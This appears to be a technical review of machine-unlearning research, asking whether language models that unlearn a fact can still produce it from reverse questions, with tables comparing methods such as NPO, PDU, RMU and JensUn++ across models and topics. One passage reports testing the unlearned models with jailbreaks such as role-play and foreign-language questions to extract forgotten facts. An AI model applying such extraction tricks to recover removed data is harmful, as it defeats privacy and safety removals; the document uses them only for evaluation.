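Qian and colleagues ask whether an unlearned fact leaks through six patterns of reasoning. One of them works backwards, from a consequence that didn't happen to a premise that must be false. For example, if all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and someone doesn't learn it, that person isn't one of his students. Another works by elimination. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model lost after NPO, so higher figures mean more forgetting:

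| Model | Direct question | Chain of facts | Backward inference | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 60.6% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.4% | 25.3% | 51.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.9% | 65.9% | 41.8% | 15.9% |

Elimination recovered the most on both Qwen models, perhaps partly because ruling out alternatives makes the answer easier to guess. Backward inference had no consistent effect. It also tests a logical step, whereas a reverse question asks the model to find a subject from its object. The results support testing a fact in several ways, but they don't show that forgetting is weaker in reverse.

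### The case for leaving the reverse alone

A serious argument against removing reverse answers is that they are usually names of things the model should still know. "Challenger" answers many more harmless questions than "73 seconds" does, and training a model to withhold the name in one answer may make it withhold the name in others. In RWKU the target is a whole person, so losing the name is intended, but someone who wants a single fact removed doesn't want that loss. Also, anyone who asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds already has the number, and the shuttle's name isn't a secret.

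This argument is convincing for famous events and weak for personal data. Someone who has a passport number may not know whose it is, and someone who wants a person's birthday can ask about every possible date. The argument is also as much about how to remove the reverse answer as about whether to remove it. One safeguard is to test whether the model can still answer harmless questions that have the same answer as the forgotten fact, here "Challenger". FaithUn, a benchmark that Qian and colleagues describe, has 4,671 such questions.

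Fact removal allows a model to keep answering "Challenger." A model that had never learned the time of the break-up would respond the same way whether the question gave the correct 73 seconds or a false 41 seconds. Suppose the original model says "Challenger" 95% of the time with the correct number and 60% with the false one. If unlearning lowers the first rate to 60%, the model still often gives the name, but the correct number no longer helps it do so. If unlearning instead lowers that rate to zero and leaves the other at 60%, the model still treats the two numbers differently, and someone comparing its answers could work out which number is correct.

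## Can unlearning be made to work in both directions?

The simplest remedy is to put reverse questions in the forget set. The forget loss then acts on "Challenger" as an answer, just as it acts on "73 seconds" in a direct question. Peleg and colleagues did this in SUITE's own training set. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on it with the same six methods that they had tried on LKF*, the direct-only set. The table shows the forget rates for the Challenger disaster:

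| Method | Reverse, trained on LKF* | Reverse, trained on SUITE | Direct, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| PDU | 92% | 24% | 12% |
| RMU | 100% | 96% | 8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| GradDiff | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The NPO model went from 23 reverse answers to none and the PDU model from 23 to six, while the RMU model kept 24 of its 25. GradDiff's low reverse rate is also more meaningful after SUITE than after LKF*, when it came with wide damage. The model's overall retain score after SUITE was 45.2%, not far below the untouched model's 51.1%.

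### Did the reverse questions cause the change?

SUITE differs from LKF* in more than its reverse questions. Its retain set adds questions about the shuttle itself, general-knowledge questions, questions with the same form as the forget questions, and questions that use words from the topic in other contexts. Peleg and colleagues also retuned each method, with new learning rates and loss weights.

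Removing only the reverse questions from SUITE would show how much they contribute, but no published ablation does this. The three data ablations instead remove the same-form questions, the general knowledge or the questions with shared words. All three use JensUn++, which kept only one reverse answer even after direct-only training. It would therefore be a poor choice for testing the effect of the reverse questions, and NPO or PDU would be much better.

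The tuning runs show that the new settings can't explain the change. With the same learning rate and loss weights, PDU had a reverse rate of 92% after LKF* and 8% after SUITE. For NPO, two runs with nearly the same settings gave 92% and 4%.

Another possible explanation is pairing, which matches each retain example with a forget example of the same form. Removing pairing raised the reverse rate after SUITE from 24% to 60% for PDU, but only from 0% to 12% for NPO. Pairing clearly helped PDU, but it can't explain most of NPO's fall from 92%.

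The other possible cause, the larger retain set, is unlikely because extra examples of what to keep should, if anything, make a model less likely to lose the name "Challenger". The reverse questions are therefore the most likely cause. But because they all have the same answer, the fall from 23 answers to none may be one change in the model rather than 23.

### Methods that kept the reverse answers

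Adding reverse questions isn't enough for every method. Peleg and colleagues tried ten methods on the Challenger topic, including four that this comparison with LKF* leaves out. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't refer back to the original model. WGA is gradient ascent with more weight on tokens the model is confident about, SatImp reweights the forget loss in a related way, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own output with the unwanted tokens toned down. The table gives the lowest and highest forget rates across all the settings they tried, always with reverse questions in training:

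| Method | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| SatImp | 28–60% | 76–100% |
| SimNPO | 24–48% | 56–80% |
| UNDIAL | 4–76% | 64–100% |
| RMU | 48–80% | 76–96% |
| WGA | 12–44% | 8–52% |

More aggressive training didn't solve the problem. At its highest learning rate, UNDIAL left a model that answered 1.2% of the retain questions and scored 23.4% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing. This model still named Challenger for 16 of the 25 facts, probably because "Challenger" was one of the few things it could still output about space shuttles and it had about 30 attempts per fact. A model this damaged is unlikely to have recalled 16 separate facts about the disaster.

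The forget set contains far fewer reverse questions than direct ones. Each fact appears 15 times as a direct question and three times as a reverse question, which makes 375 direct and 75 reverse examples. If this imbalance were the main obstacle, every method should forget less in reverse. At the lowest learning rate tested for each method, some did and some didn't:

| Method | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
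|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 52% | 96% |
| PDU | 56% | 96% |
| JensUn++ | 76% | 64% |
| NPO | 40% | 8% |
| GradDiff | 40% | 4% |

NPO and GradDiff lost the reverse answers first, which is less surprising if we count examples per answer instead of per fact. "Challenger" is the answer in all 75 reverse examples, while a detail such as "73 seconds" is the answer in only 15. A method that pushes down particular answers therefore trains on the name five times as much as on any one detail. In a forget set with many subjects, each name might be the answer only three times, and the imbalance could then matter a great deal. Peleg and colleagues didn't vary the ratio.

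Some of the variation between settings looks like noise. As WGA's learning rate rose, its reverse rate fell from 48% to 8%, then rose to 32% and 44%. Each setting was run only once, so a gap of 20 or 30 points between two settings is weak evidence of a real difference.

### How JensUn++ trains a refusal

JensUn++ keeps JensUn's way of measuring the distance between the model's output and a refusal, but changes how it trains that refusal.

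JensUn++ first changes the wording of the refusal that the model is trained to give. Training with JensUn's target, "No idea", often produces strings such as "NoNoNo". For JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues asked the original model questions it couldn't answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln had for breakfast on a particular morning. They took its reply and put "Unfortunately," in front, so that Llama's target became "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The extra word makes the refusal more durable. When they later retrained the model on other material, 4% of the reverse answers came back if the target had included the word, compared with 20% if it hadn't.

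The next change is the delayed refusal, in which the training text contains part of the old answer before the refusal. If the old answer has $|y|$ tokens, the probability of including the first $i$ of them is

$$\pi(0)=\tfrac12,\qquad \pi(i)=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1/i}{\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}1/k}\quad\text{for } i\ge 1$$

For a three-token answer, half of the examples start with the refusal, 27% put one token of the answer before it, 14% put two and 9% put all three. At each position occupied by the old answer, the training target is still the first word of the refusal.

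JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training. Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the forget and retain losses at the model's output. The total loss is

$$\lambda_F\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_F+\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert g_R\rVert}{\lVert g_F\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the chosen weights of 0.33 and 1, the forget gradient is always about a third as large as the retain gradient, however large it was before scaling. The rule applies only when both losses are above a small threshold. Otherwise $\alpha$ would be zero at the first step, when the model has not yet moved away from the original, and training would never begin.

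The last part is pairing forget questions with retain questions of the same form. A question about Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres might be paired with one about how many seconds Challenger flew, and a fill-in-the-blank sentence with another fill-in-the-blank sentence. The model then can't use the form of a question to decide whether to refuse. Some retain examples also follow a forget question and its refusal, so the model practises refusing one question and then answering a harmless one.

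Without the delayed refusal, the model revealed 16% of the facts in reverse and 40% in response to direct or indirect questions, while the model trained with the full method revealed none. Its training loss had fallen below one millionth, so it had learned to refuse the training questions almost perfectly but hadn't learned to refuse new wordings of them. JensUn also reached 0% on this training set without a delayed refusal, perhaps because it used a higher learning rate, so the step isn't essential for forgetting in both directions.

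### Four topics and three models

Peleg and colleagues chose the settings by looking at scores on the Challenger test questions, including the reverse ones. The other three topics are therefore a fairer test. The next table gives the reverse forget rates for all 100 facts when the models unlearned the topics in turn or all at once:

| Method | Llama: in turn | All at once | Ministral: in turn | All at once | Qwen: in turn | All at once |
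|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 91% | 91% | 85% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| GradDiff | 29% | 23% | 1% | 29% | 53% | 47% |
| NPO | 20% | 26% | 26% | 45% | 0% | 37% |
| PDU | 18% | 46% | 5% | 59% | 1% | 33% |
| JensUn | 9% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Only JensUn++ stayed at or below 3% throughout, although JensUn came close. For the other methods, success on Challenger did not reliably carry over to other topics. After Llama had unlearned the topics in turn, GradDiff and PDU left a gap like NPO's. Llama gave no reverse answers about Challenger with either method, but its reverse rates for the Salem witch trials were 72% with GradDiff and 60% with PDU. For all three methods, the direct or indirect rate for Salem was at most 28%. A model can therefore forget mainly in one direction even after training on both.

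Reverse questions also revealed more facts than attempts to trick the models did. When the topics were unlearned one after another, adding jailbreaks to the test, such as role-play and questions in French or Spanish, raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points for any method or model.

When Peleg and colleagues retrained the models on the retain questions after unlearning all topics at once, the reverse rates changed as follows:

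| Method | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 23% → 46% | 29% → 47% | 47% → 44% |
| NPO | 26% → 33% | 45% → 42% | 37% → 34% |
| PDU | 46% → 52% | 59% → 66% | 33% → 53% |
| JensUn | 0% → 5% | 10% → 27% | 0% → 11% |
| JensUn++ | 3% → 1% | 0% → 2% | 1% → 1% |

After retraining on the retain questions, models unlearned with JensUn++ recovered very few of their answers to reverse questions. This was true even of Ministral, which recovered many of its answers to direct or indirect questions. But the retain questions may rarely have had the name of a forgotten topic as their answer. If so, the retraining gave the models little practice at producing those names.

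JensUn held up less well here than in earlier work. Singh and colleagues reported little recovery after retraining JensUn models on unrelated topics or on the retain set, but in Ministral, the share of facts revealed by any type of question rose from 20% to 45%.

### What the models lost

Forgetting in both directions could make a model worse at related questions or leave it unable to reply sensibly. The table shows both kinds of damage after the models unlearned the topics one after another. "Gibberish" is the share of incoherent replies to questions about the facts to be forgotten. "Same subject" is the score on facts the models should still know about the shuttle, Steve Jobs and Britney Spears, so higher is better.

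| Method | Llama: gibberish | Same subject | Ministral: gibberish | Same subject | Qwen: gibberish | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.4% | 44.0% | 0.2% | 38.7% | 0.7% | 40.0% |
| GradDiff | 84.1% | 17.3% | 94.1% | 12.0% | 30.2% | 18.7% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 24.0% | 12.8% | 25.3% | 30.2% | 9.3% |
| PDU | 79.6% | 30.7% | 58.0% | 18.7% | 91.8% | 13.3% |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 25.3% | 73.2% | 24.0% | 91.9% | 38.7% |
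| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 38.7% | 0.0% | 29.3% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

The gibberish rates are reliable. In a check of 278 replies, human readers disagreed with the judge about only four.

JensUn++ lowered scores on the same subjects by 2.7 to 9.4 points. The loss was larger when Ministral unlearned all the topics at once, and its score fell from 38.7% to 22.7%. This was also the only case in which no type of question could reveal any of the facts unlearned with JensUn++.

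Unlearning the reverse doesn't necessarily cause these losses. On other facts about the shuttle, JensUn++ scored zero after direct-only training but 36% after training on SUITE, compared with 44% for the untouched model. The improvement probably came from the examples of shuttle facts to keep, which more than offset any harm from the reverse questions. Measuring that harm would require comparing two forget sets, one with reverse questions and one without, each combined with the same retain set.

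The same-subject score also misses some unwanted refusals because it counts only correct answers. For example, the untouched Llama gave a wrong answer when asked what material covered the shuttle's nose cap, and the JensUn++ model refused to answer. The refusal did not lower the score, even though the question was harmless.

On Qwen, NPO and PDU brought reverse rates close to zero but severely damaged the model. A judge compared the unlearned models' replies to ordinary requests with those of the original model, on a scale where 50% means equally good. NPO scored 12.5% and PDU 8.1%. JensUn++ scored 36.2%, which is still a clear decline. On Llama and Ministral, JensUn++ scored 48.5% and 45.9%.

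### Models that fill in hidden words

Masked diffusion models can predict a name from a detail as easily as a detail from a name, so they might also forget both directions more readily. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for them called masked diffusion unlearning (MDU). It trains the model to respond to a question about the facts it should forget as if the question were hidden.

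In each training step, the model gets the question $x$ and a copy $y_t$ of the answer with some tokens hidden. A frozen copy of the original model gets the same partly hidden answer, but with the whole question hidden as well. Training then brings the model's predictions for the hidden answer tokens closer to those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_t)\;\Big\|\;\tfrac1Z\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid m,y_t)^{\tau}\right)$$

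The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two distributions are, $m$ is the hidden question, $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The target is the frozen copy's prediction when $\tau=1$, and it makes every token equally likely when $\tau=0$.

The model can predict in any order, but this loss covers only the answer. If the forget set contains only direct questions, the name is always visible in the question, so training never requires the model to recover the name from the detail. Lee and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when they hid the question. MDU reduced this difference by 20.6% for tokens that the model recalls from memory, but by only 3.8% for tokens that it can copy from the question, such as names. The reverse answers could therefore survive unlearning. Guo and colleagues made forward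 edits to the same two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and found that the edits hardly affected reverse questions.

The published results don't test this. MDU with $\tau=0$ cut LLaDA's overlap with the forgotten answers about TOFU's fictitious authors from 88.4% to 6.9%, whereas NPO cut it to 37.2%. But the score combines all the questions, and the forget set already includes some that ask for an author's name. On RWKU's attack questions, the overlap fell from 46.9% to 1.5% in LLaDA and from 45.7% to 21.8% in Dream. Reverse queries are one of the nine kinds of attack, but Lee and colleagues don't score them separately. They do show single cases in which the name was lost, such as LLaDA answering "Bruce Willis" instead of "Bruce Lee" when asked for the main actor in *Enter the Dragon*.

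Two outputs in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) seem to show forgetting in only one direction, but the model may have guessed one of the answers. After MDU with $\tau=1$, LLaDA gave the wrong name when asked about a fictitious author born in Seoul on a certain date. When the question named the author, Ji-Yeon Park, the model correctly said she was born in Seoul. A model that had never heard of her might well guess Seoul from her Korean name, but it could hardly guess her name from her place and date of birth. One such pair is therefore very weak evidence about how the model stores the fact.

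Garber and Tirer trace MDU's leaks to causes unrelated to the direction of the question. Hiding only part of the answer can leave a name such as "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" visible to the frozen copy, so the target may still point to the old answer. MDU's loss also has little effect when the model gives an answer a probability close to 100%. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, the model gives the old answer a probability of 99.9%, and the target is 50%, the gradient on the old answer's score is about 0.007. Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula raises it to about 0.5. JensUn's forget loss also starts with a small gradient, which Singh and colleagues count as an advantage because it protects the model's other abilities.

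EMDU, an improved version of MDU, swaps the two distributions and hides the whole answer from the frozen copy. In the reported tests, the model forgot at least as well as with MDU, usually by giving an empty reply to forget questions, and kept more of its other knowledge. Like MDU, EMDU trains only on the answer, so training directly against the name would still require reverse questions in the forget set.
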